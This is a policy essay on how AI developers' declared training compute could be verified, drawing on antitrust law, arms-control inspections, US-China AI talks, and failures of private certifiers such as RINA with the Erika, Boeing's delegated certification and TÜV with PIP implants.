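Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint commitment to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that existing laws that shield joint research give only partial protection. A new lawsuit accuses leading AI developers of coordinating a slowdown, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update*. Developers that inspected one another would have to show that they were checking past conduct and not coordinating their future pace.

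Companies have had little official guidance on which kinds of collaboration with competitors are legal. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024, and in February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. In April the department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

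The closest official precedent is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity, described in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The statement assured companies that they could normally share technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but this assurance did not cover prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. The logs of a finished training run fall between these two categories because they are technical records that also reveal what a model cost to train and how much computing capacity the developer has.

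Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried to attach a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, the proposal by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. None of these categories clearly includes a false compute figure, so peer inspectors could not safely rely on the exemption even if Congress passed it.

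Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said combining regulation with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning established companies would use it to keep out new ones. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse. OpenAI itself has said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind need no waiver. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, likewise argues that the law does not prohibit genuine work on safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether that is enough protection for competitors who agree to delay new capabilities. The case for an exemption is weaker for inspections alone, because competitors can check one another's past runs without agreeing on future ones.

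Two less drastic measures could reduce the uncertainty. An article in Lawfare suggests that the agencies promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, instead of treating it as automatically illegal. Companies can also describe a planned scheme to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would currently object. ProMarket recommends these letters as a way to limit the information AI companies exchange. A letter would not stop private plaintiffs or European regulators from suing, but a scheme with written limits would be easier to defend.

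### Firewalled teams

Companies planning a merger face a similar problem, since they need to study each other's business while they still compete. They often use a clean team, made up of outside advisers or staff with no commercial role, who see the sensitive figures and pass on only what the decision requires. An inspection scheme could apply similar limits to peer inspectors.

While on loan, the engineers would work for a separate body and take no instructions from their employers. They would examine only completed runs, while officials would read any reports about planned ones. The engineers would work on the inspected company's premises or in a secure facility and take no notes away. The regulator would receive the evidence and a finding on whether the declared total was correct within an agreed margin, but the engineers' employers would learn nothing. This arrangement would meet most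 of the conditions Mondaq recommends for safety collaborations, including a narrow purpose and independent commercial decisions.

A firewall between inspectors and their employers can block documents more easily than it can keep inspectors from using what they remember. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) does not have this problem, because its members want the staff they lend to return with better ways of running a plant. An AI engineer who returned with better ways of training a model would have taken the inspected company's secrets, so the scheme would need a waiting period before inspectors resumed work on training.

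A waiting period would add to the earlier estimate of 270 weeks of work for checking 18 declared runs. If every inspector did one inspection and then waited 26 weeks, the total would rise to 738 weeks, or more than 16 people working 45 weeks a year. If each did three inspections in a row before waiting, the total would be 426 weeks, or between nine and ten people. Longer loans require fewer people, but they let an engineer compare the secrets of three companies. During the wait, inspectors could train officials or improve the inspection methods.

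Inspectors would be harder to keep anonymous than in a larger industry. Senior engineers often know one another from previous jobs, and the inspected company would see the inspectors in person. It is more realistic to hide which inspector raised a problem. Each inspector could report doubts privately to an official, who would question the company on behalf of the whole team.

An official leading the inspection team could also help with false accusations by sending disputed calculations to an engineer from outside the industry and penalizing any inspector who had invented a breach. But a government that could do this would already employ people able to judge the evidence, and would need peer inspectors mainly to make up for a shortage of staff.

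### Using competitors as informants

AI companies do not seem eager to inspect one another. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Experts interviewed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) said the companies wanted neutral, government-backed verification because none could credibly slow down alone.

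A competitor can still help with inspection without entering a rival's buildings. Its engineers study every important new model and may be the first to notice that one performs far better than its declared compute would suggest. They also hear from chip suppliers and job applicants about clusters missing from public lists. The competitor could pass this information to the regulator, which would use its own powers to demand the logs. The competitor would not see the rival's secrets, and the rival need not learn who complained.

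The regulator would have to expect some malicious tips, but it could ask for specific evidence before acting and fine any company that knowingly supplied false information. In the model, this raises *qF* without raising *r*. Alaga and Schuett suggest a compatible arrangement for dangerous capabilities, in which a single auditor works with several developers and tells all of them when one model fails its tests. The developers would not have to contact one another, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

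Regulators can reward a true report as well. The European carmakers' agreement came to light because one of them, Daimler, told the Commission about it. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million under a policy that spares the first company to confess. An AI regulator could offer the same immunity to a developer that admitted understating its compute and gave evidence that others had done the same. If two companies had been accepting each other's false figures, each would then have to worry that the other would confess first.

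## Rival states as inspectors of one another

Rival states that inspect each other have no government above them, as competing companies do, to settle a disputed finding or fine whichever side lied. If American inspectors found an undeclared training run in China, the United States could complain, retaliate or leave the agreement, but nobody could make China pay a penalty. Even so, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile bases and factories while they still aimed nuclear weapons at each other.

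### Resident inspectors at missile plants

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by May 1991, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. One Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, kept making a permitted missile with a stage that looked from the outside like part of a banned one. The treaty therefore let the United States watch the factory's gates for up to 13 years. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked every truck that left, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

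Each government opened its own sites in exchange for access to the other's. It also had a reason to treat visiting inspectors fairly, since obstruction in Utah could lead to obstruction at Votkinsk. When companies inspect each other, fear of retaliation can keep an inspector quiet, but between these governments it also kept the hosts cooperative.

The inspectors had only narrow questions to answer. On visits to missile bases, they could measure a container that was too small to hold a banned missile, but they could not open it. Only the hosts could take photographs, at the inspectors' request, and each side received a copy. Someone from each side signed every measurement, which made a false accusation hard to sustain. Either country could also reject inspectors on the other's list. The EU's rules do not give AI providers this veto.

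Inspectors of AI developers could count chips in much the same way. But a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or running one for customers, so inspectors would have to read records of the chips' work to calculate total compute.

Either country could also leave the treaty, which made it less risky to join. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, citing Russian violations, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so its collapse is weak evidence of how well the inspectors had worked.

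Six months' notice of withdrawal would give less protection in an AI agreement than in a missile treaty, because a country that leaves a missile treaty has to build new missiles, while a developer that still has its chips could restart a forbidden training run the same day.

Long residence also led to lasting friendships and even marriages between inspectors and their hosts, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. In factory audits, familiarity was associated with slightly fewer reported violations. The inspectors at Votkinsk, however, had no client to please, because they worked for a government that wanted to hear about any breach.

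### What 33 treaties have in common

The INF Treaty was typical of agreements between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They sorted inspectors into three types:

- party-on-party inspectors, whom the states send to each other
- inspectors from a new organisation that the treaty creates
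- delegated inspectors, who belong to an existing organisation.

Bilateral treaties used inspectors from the other party 95 per cent of the time and inspectors from an organisation 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an organisation 47.4 per cent of the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can arrange mutual visits, but hundreds of such arrangements would be hard to coordinate. A neutral organisation's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

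These percentages rest on small numbers. If each of the 99 mechanisms counts once, the only split that produces both figures is 61 bilateral mechanisms, 3 of which used an organisation's inspectors, and 38 multilateral ones, 18 of which did. Even in multilateral treaties, slightly more than half of the mechanisms did without an organisation. Mechanisms from the same treaty are also not independent cases, because the same negotiators wrote them. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. It records which mechanisms treaties provided for, not whether they caught violations, and it cannot include agreements that failed because the parties could not settle on inspectors.

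Organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals that transmit data, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other did. All ten clauses that forbade interference with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance were in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a multilateral AI treaty to include such a clause, because states will probably use their own intelligence to look for undeclared data centres.

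### Brazil and Argentina

Brazil and Argentina had both developed uranium enrichment, which can produce fuel for reactors or bombs, and each worried about the other's intentions. In 1991 they founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, a rare case of two states inspecting each other through a joint organisation. The agency sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. Most inspectors work in their own country's nuclear sector and join the agency for particular inspections, so it can draw on scarce specialists without employing them all year.

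The IAEA inspects the same plants and reaches its own conclusions. This protects other countries in case the two neighbours agree to overlook each other's breaches, as two AI developers might.

Brazil also wanted to keep a commercial secret from the IAEA, the design of the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant. In 2004 the two sides agreed that panels would hide much of the equipment, while inspectors could still measure the uranium that went in and came out. An AI inspector could similarly check chips, electricity and running time without seeing a model's design, but the utilisation figure would remain in doubt.

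Brazil and Argentina are an encouraging example but an easier case than the United States and China. Neither had nuclear weapons to give up, and by 1991 both had elected governments that wanted better relations.

### Chemical weapons and the inspection nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on international staff for inspections. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 100 inspectors, who routinely visit the sites that governments declare.

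The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

The accused state can protect its unrelated secrets through managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. If it withholds something, it must try to prove by other means that it has not broken the convention.

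Managed access would need different rules for compute. Chemical inspectors may be able to work with the computers switched off, because a sample can reveal a banned substance, but the evidence of a training run is on the computers. A developer could instead show the inspectors how many chips each job used and for how long, while hiding the job's name and the model's design. The inspectors might then need a re-run to test utilisation, which would expose more information.

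No state has requested a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states do not use such powers when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. An accuser also risks a challenge in return, and embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing. The power may have discouraged some cheating, but there is no way to tell because nobody has used it. An AI treaty that depended on one government accusing another could have the same problem, particularly if the accused were the United States or China.

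### Inspectors inside American and Chinese AI companies

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, which would go much further than any of these treaties. American and Chinese inspectors would work on site at each other's leading AI companies and data centres, question staff and examine equipment. They would also have read-only access to almost everything else, including internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

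Rival states would inspect one another to enforce a joint slowdown of AI development, including limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves. AI Frontiers argues that enforcement needs no new technology, because companies already log their experiments and monitor their employees' screens. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records for suspicious activity.

With such access, inspectors would have a good chance of exposing a false compute figure. Engineers discuss utilisation in messages and record it in logs, so a developer that reported 35 per cent when the true figure was 40 would have to falsify both. But inspection would require many people. If five American developers each hosted 30 inspectors, as Votkinsk did, China would need 150, more than the OPCW has for the whole world.

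To find projects outside the known companies, AI Frontiers relies mainly on chip makers' production and sales records, with satellite images and electricity data as a further check. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, so most of the records are in one place. But China is building its own chip industry, and American inspectors could not use TSMC's records to check that industry's output.

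AI Frontiers compares its proposal to Cold War inspections, in which rival states counted warheads at each other's bases. That precedent supports letting rivals onto sensitive sites, but it gives much less support to letting them read everything, because the inspectors could not look through weapon designs or engineers' correspondence.

### Whether the secrets already leak

American and Chinese inspectors could learn trade secrets from the other country's AI developers, but AI Frontiers argues that this would change little because states can get these secrets anyway. Employees change jobs, publish research and describe breakthroughs on company message boards. Governments can bribe or coerce staff, hack networks and plant spyware in hardware. AI Frontiers expects that if one country raced ahead, its rival would soon catch up in algorithms, even after companies had closed the easiest routes.

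These are plausible ways for secrets to leak, but AI Frontiers does not measure how many do. The think tank IFP estimates that Chinese and openly released models trail the most advanced ones by about eight months. The gap might mean some American secrets are still safe. It might also reflect China's shortage of advanced chips, which would hold its developers back even if they knew every American method. A shorter gap would not prove theft either, since Chinese engineers make discoveries of their own.

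Even a serious leak is usually slower and less complete than inspection. Suppose a company makes 20 useful discoveries a year, and a rival learns half of them through leaks, six months late. Inspectors who could read the company's code and messages might learn all 20 within weeks. How much more inspection would reveal than leaks depends on the kind of secret.

| Secret | How a rival might learn it today | What whole-lab inspection would add |
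|---|---|---|
| General methods | Papers and former employees | Earlier and fuller knowledge |
| Training code and logs | Hacking or bribed staff | Direct, continuous access |
| Failed experiments | Conversations with staff | A searchable record |
| A model's parameters | Theft of very large files | No planned access, but knowledge of where the company keeps them |

Inspectors could also learn how to sabotage a rival's AI development. AI Frontiers suggests that a country could slow a rival by poisoning its training data or attacking its chips. Both would be easier for someone who had studied the rival's code and data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of computing equipment can reveal strategic information.

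A slowdown would make stolen methods less valuable, because if a country used them, the rival's inspectors at its companies might notice. This protection would end with the agreement, and a country that left would keep everything its inspectors had learned. The leading country would therefore have more to lose, even though both sides had the same rights.

The claim that inspection adds little is unproven, and it is probably wrong for training code and logs. Inspection could still be worthwhile if the alternative was an uncontrolled race, which is the main concern in AI Frontiers. An agreement that limited only the size of training runs would need much less access, because inspectors could check a compute total from logs, bills and selected re-runs without reading most messages or research code.

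### Tools and places that hide secrets

IFP agrees that a dependable agreement today would probably require intrusive measures by governments, such as large-scale inspections and the closure of data centres. But it fears that without better tools, slowing AI development could in practice mean stopping it, since inspectors could not tell dangerous work from useful work. It therefore wants the US government to invest in tools that reveal only whether a developer has kept to the rules.

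One such tool would be an AI inspector that reads a developer's sensitive files, reports only whether the developer broke the agreement, and then erases its memory. Both countries would have to trust the same AI system, which would be difficult because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board points out, present techniques cannot reliably verify a model's inner workings for another party.

Confidential computing is closer to use. Recent chips can run a program that both sides have reviewed, on data that each side keeps private, and reveal only the result. The UN board doubts that this would be secure against every government. The most optimistic estimate is that more secure hardware would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to develop, and the most pessimistic view is that it is impossible.

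The two countries could also jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. Inspectors could re-run parts of a declared training run there, so the developer would not have to send its code to a machine the rival controlled. The centre would not help inspectors find undeclared runs.

Engineers have begun to test some of these ideas. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that repeats computations on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a test site at the startup Lucid Computing where a government-funded team attacks verification tools and publishes their failures. Amodo has a commercial interest because it builds verification equipment, but published failures are good evidence regardless of who funds the testing.

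IFP would go further with a competition between teams that each control a small cluster. The teams would make mock agreements about how to use their clusters, and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team had cheated. This would supply evidence that the field lacks. IFP estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on these technologies, none of which is mature.

### A permanent AI inspectorate

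Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation, because they think that an AI treaty would need many members and that exchanges between two states would not be enough. They would model its institutions on the OPCW and its monitoring on the organisation that watches for nuclear tests, which has a network of 337 facilities. The AI body would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and make further visits when a member state asked or the data looked suspicious.

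A sufficiently unusual reading would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the unused chemical inspections. But if most alarms were false, as they would be with the 95 per cent accurate classifier described earlier, governments would soon object to the visits. The organisation could reduce these objections by also inspecting some sites at random, so that a visit would not imply guilt.

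The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a simpler starting point. Developers would notify their own government or an international body before a very large training run, and cloud providers would confirm the notification before supplying the chips. This would not cover developers that own their data centres unless someone else inspected the data centres.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues name three ways AI is harder to inspect than weapons. The most fundamental is that the same chips can train a medical model or a tool for cyberattacks, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. Inspectors may therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A treaty based on a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations, would avoid much of this difficulty because the threshold applies whatever the model is for. However, compute is only a rough proxy for danger.

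Pay is another obstacle. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, which drives away experienced staff. States could borrow engineers from their own AI companies, as Brazil and Argentina borrow nuclear specialists, but those engineers would be studying their employers' foreign competitors.

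AI also changes faster than weapons. Chemical inspectors still largely follow procedures from 1997, but AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. A partial solution is to copy the INF Treaty's Special Verification Commission, in which the two parties agreed on detailed procedures for Votkinsk in December 1988, a year after signing the treaty. Such a commission could update the rules for counting compute without parliaments having to ratify a new treaty each time.

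### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to resume official talks about AI but have not announced any inspections. Their previous official dialogue on AI was in May 2024 (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new one. In September the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

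US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could give officials some practice in working together, but would not let either country check what the other reported.

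After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

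In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes an international inspectorate unlikely while he is president. He might accept a bilateral arrangement more easily, and IFP recommends that the two governments use their dialogue to prepare verification measures. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

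The dispute over chips makes even a simple inventory difficult. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, and China objected. An honest list of the chips in Chinese data centres would show American officials which restricted chips had reached China despite the controls, and perhaps how. China has little reason to provide that list while the United States could use it to tighten its controls.

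## Private inspectors who certify for the state: ships, aircraft and medical devices

Governments have let private bodies inspect on their behalf since the 19th century. In 1865 a boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several others. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV, or technical inspection association, as Koivula and Tlaie recount. German states later accepted inspections by such associations in place of their own. The members had good reason to want strict inspectors, because an explosion destroyed the owner's property and the other members shared the cost through the insurance. An AI developer loses nothing comparable if an inspector misses a false compute figure.

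When a state accepts a private inspector's certificate as its own, the inspector has more power than an ordinary auditor. The inspector decides whether a ship may sail, an aircraft may carry passengers or a surgeon may use an implant. An auditor in Illinois will write a report, but the developer may keep selling its model whatever the auditor finds.

Classification societies certify ships for flag states, the countries where the ships are registered. In the United States, employees of aircraft makers certify designs and aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In the EU, companies called notified bodies certify medical devices.

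| | Ships | Aircraft | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the inspector | The flag state authorises several societies and the owner picks one | The FAA authorises the manufacturer, which picks its own employees | A national authority approves the bodies and the manufacturer picks one |
| Who pays | The shipowner | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| What the certificate permits | International voyages | Use of a design, or delivery of one aircraft | Sale throughout the EU |
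| Who supervises | The flag state, and in Europe also the Commission | The FAA | The national authority |
| Who is liable for a bad certificate | The society, unless it shares the state's immunity | Mainly the manufacturer | The manufacturer, and the notified body if it was careless |

### Ships and the Erika

The tanker Erika, sailing under the Maltese flag, broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999 while carrying almost 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, and polluted several hundred kilometres of coast. The owner had paid the Italian classification society RINA both to rate the ship's condition, a private service in which RINA gave it the highest class, and to issue safety certificates on Malta's behalf.

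The official French investigation, CPEM's *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*, traces the break-up to a badly corroded ballast tank, which holds seawater to keep a ship stable. Experts appointed by the French courts also blamed corrosion, according to ITIC's *ERIKA*. RINA's own inquiry, described in MarineLink's *RINA Report Deflects Sole Blame In Ship's Loss*, concluded that someone had misjudged and mishandled an early crack in the hull. CPEM's calculations count against that explanation because they show that the crew reduced the strain on the ship by moving liquid between tanks.

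RINA had known about the corrosion for almost two years. Before accepting the ship in 1998, it sent a surveyor aboard for two days, who found holes in the main deck. The deck plates had lost 18 to 68 per cent of their thickness in the places examined. One ballast tank was in extremely bad condition, and the surveyor could not enter the matching tank on the other side, the one that later failed. The surveyor reported to head office that the ship was unacceptable without major repairs.

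The owner had repairs done at a yard in Montenegro that summer, while a contractor measured the thickness of the steel at about 7,000 points. CPEM considers this too few points for a ship of that size, and notes that RINA's surveyor was not always present during the work. In November 1999 another RINA surveyor took at most a brief look at the tank that later failed. He saw enough wear to ask for new measurements by the end of January. RINA extended the ship's certificates until then, but the ship sank 18 days after the survey ended.

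RINA had a reason to be lenient, since the Erika's owner paid it and could switch to another classification society. The ship had already been with three others. But RINA did not behave like an inspector that only wanted to keep its customers. It had at first rejected the ship, and in August 1999 it advised Malta to suspend the safety approval of the company that managed it, which was also a paying client.

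The first surveyor recognised the danger, so a lack of skill does not explain the failure well either. According to MarineLink, though, RINA had not gathered useful information about the Erika's sister ships, all of which had suffered structural problems.

Other inspectors knew even less. The law firm Hesketh Henry counted 16 inspections of the ship by officials in foreign ports between 1991 and 1999. Oil companies inspected it seven times in its last year. CPEM found that neither group had examined the internal structure, usually because the ship was loading or unloading. In their reports on the ballast tanks, the oil companies' inspectors mostly repeated what the captains had said. A developer's compute report could likewise pass many inspections if every inspector relied on the same summary of the training logs.

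Malta's supervision was weak. A service company paid by the owner carried out a survey on Malta's behalf in May 1999. RINA advised Malta to suspend the manager's approval, which RINA had no power to do itself, but Malta ignored the advice. CPEM thinks that events might have gone differently if Malta had acted. That is uncertain, because the approval covered the manager's safety procedures, and suspending it would not have repaired the tank.

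The EU tightened its rules on classification societies in 2001 and again in 2009. The European Commission now decides which societies EU countries may use and assesses each one at least every two years. It can withdraw a society's recognition or fine it up to 5 per cent of its average turnover from the work the rules cover. If a shipowner changes societies, the old society must hand over the ship's full history, and the new one may not issue certificates until the owner has dealt with overdue surveys and outstanding recommendations. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from escaping an auditor's unresolved questions by switching auditors.

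The EU also forbids a classification society to depend substantially on one company for its revenue. Societies can meet this condition because they inspect thousands of ships. AI verifiers would have too few clients to meet it, so a regulator would have to relax the condition or find them another source of income.

Tankers have become much safer under this system. ITOPF, a shipowner-funded body that responds to spills, counted about 25 large oil spills from tankers a year in the 1970s and about two a year in the 2010s. Classification societies, which inspected the ships throughout, probably deserve some of the credit. But governments also required tankers to have double hulls and inspected more ships in port, so the figures don't show how much the societies contributed.

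### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

In 2009 the FAA authorised Boeing, as an organisation, to certify on its behalf. AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification* describes a new FAA office that would review the company's internal reports and audit its inspection programmes. The Boeing employees who certify, called unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft, and Boeing pays their salaries. An AI equivalent would be a developer's own engineer certifying its compute total for the government.

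This arrangement gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft well, but leaves the FAA dependent on what the company tells it. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, false readings from a single sensor had caused a new flight-control program, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly.

A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess how Boeing proposed to certify it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training pilots would need. An independent inspector given the same false account might also have missed the problem.

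The FAA office responsible for Boeing also had only about 45 staff to supervise roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated powers, or about 33 for each official. The 2019 panel found signs of undue pressure on unit members, who had a direct conflict of interest because their employer wanted the aircraft approved. It is hard to say how much this pressure affected the review of MCAS, because even a unit member who felt free to object would have needed to know what MCAS could do.

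Congress reformed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act let the FAA approve individual unit members and prohibited managers from interfering with their work. It also required an expert panel to review the whole system. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* drew on more than 250 interviews and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents.

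Boeing had by then moved its unit members away from the managers of the design teams. The panel found that this left fewer opportunities for retaliation but did not remove them all, because Boeing could still punish unit members through their pay or by ranking them high for furloughs (unpaid leave). Unit members also doubted that they could report problems safely. Boeing had enough unit members, more than 1,000, but their experience was declining because many senior staff had left or retired during the pandemic.

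The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). At a hearing that year, a member of the Senate Commerce Committee said interference with unit members was still occurring.

### How Boeing regained its powers

The FAA reduced Boeing's role in certification without closing the company down. Its own inspectors took over one task from Boeing, issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm at the end of production that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. The FAA did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after finding production faults.

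In September 2025 the FAA began returning the task to Boeing, with the company and FAA inspectors issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA had just proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for safety violations that occurred in the months around January 2024, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. FAA (2026) reports that over eight months Boeing and the FAA made comparable findings about production quality. Since 20 July 2026 Boeing has again issued the certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

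The trial is useful evidence that delegation can work in ordinary times, because Boeing employees and FAA officials each examined aircraft from the same production lines for about 17 weeks. But Boeing's staff knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA was comparing the results, so they had good reason to be careful. The announcement also gives no figures. The trial did not test design work, which is where the fault in MCAS arose. Airways points out that the decision covers certificates for individual aircraft, not Boeing's approval of the designs.

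An AI regulator could run a similar trial by splitting inspections between its own engineers and a private verifier, but too few large training runs happen each year to reveal a modest difference in strictness between them.

### Notified bodies and PIP implants

A European manufacturer of a high-risk medical device must have a notified body check the device's design and the quality system, meaning the procedures for making and testing the device. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company that grew out of another old boiler association. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times.

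From October 2002, PIP filled many of its breast implants with an unapproved silicone gel instead of the approved gel made by Nusil. French health officials discovered this during an inspection in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims worldwide in the tens of thousands. A French criminal court convicted PIP's managers of fraud, and TÜV Rheinland was recognized in the case as one of the victims, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*.

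TÜV's auditors could have found the fraud in PIP's own accounts. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, sets out the evidence. PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not invent Nusil purchases to cover the gap. The auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and at later audits up to 2009.

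They could easily have confirmed their suspicions by asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered. An unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they learned that an audit was coming.

TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because an auditor would have had to separate one gel from many other raw materials, allow for old stocks and cancelled orders, and work out how much gel each type of implant needed. TÜV also said that from 2002 to 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as those of other manufacturers. The first argument has some force for a year in which PIP bought little of the gel, but much less for a year in which it bought none. The second shows that a normal failure rate does not prove that a manufacturer is honest, which also makes it hard to measure how well notified bodies perform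 in ordinary years.

TÜV's auditors failed mainly because they did not compare PIP's purchases with its production. They had access to the purchasing records, and the comparison required no rare skills. The rules made this failure more likely by letting notified bodies announce their visits and by not requiring them to make this comparison. PIP chose and paid TÜV, which was a conflict of interest, but the ruling does not say that it influenced the auditors.

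Compute accounting relies on the same kind of comparison, using chip-hours instead of gel. A cloud provider can fill the same role as Nusil by confirming how many chip-hours it supplied.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made. The AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk AI systems, but not to check the compute behind general-purpose models.

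### When a certifier must pay

The French courts took ten years to establish that TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013 a commercial court ordered it to compensate patients and distributors, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. An appeal court cleared it in 2015. TÜV had argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

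In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a related German case that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The Cour de cassation applied this test in 2018. Jones Day (2019) explains that TÜV's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's raw-material records, so the court held that it should have investigated further.

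Under this test, an inspector could reduce the risk of liability by examining less, because an auditor who opens the accounts may find a warning sign and become liable for ignoring it. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by listing the records an inspector must examine, as the EU has since done for medical devices. An AI law could likewise require every auditor to compare the declared training runs with scheduler logs and cloud bills.

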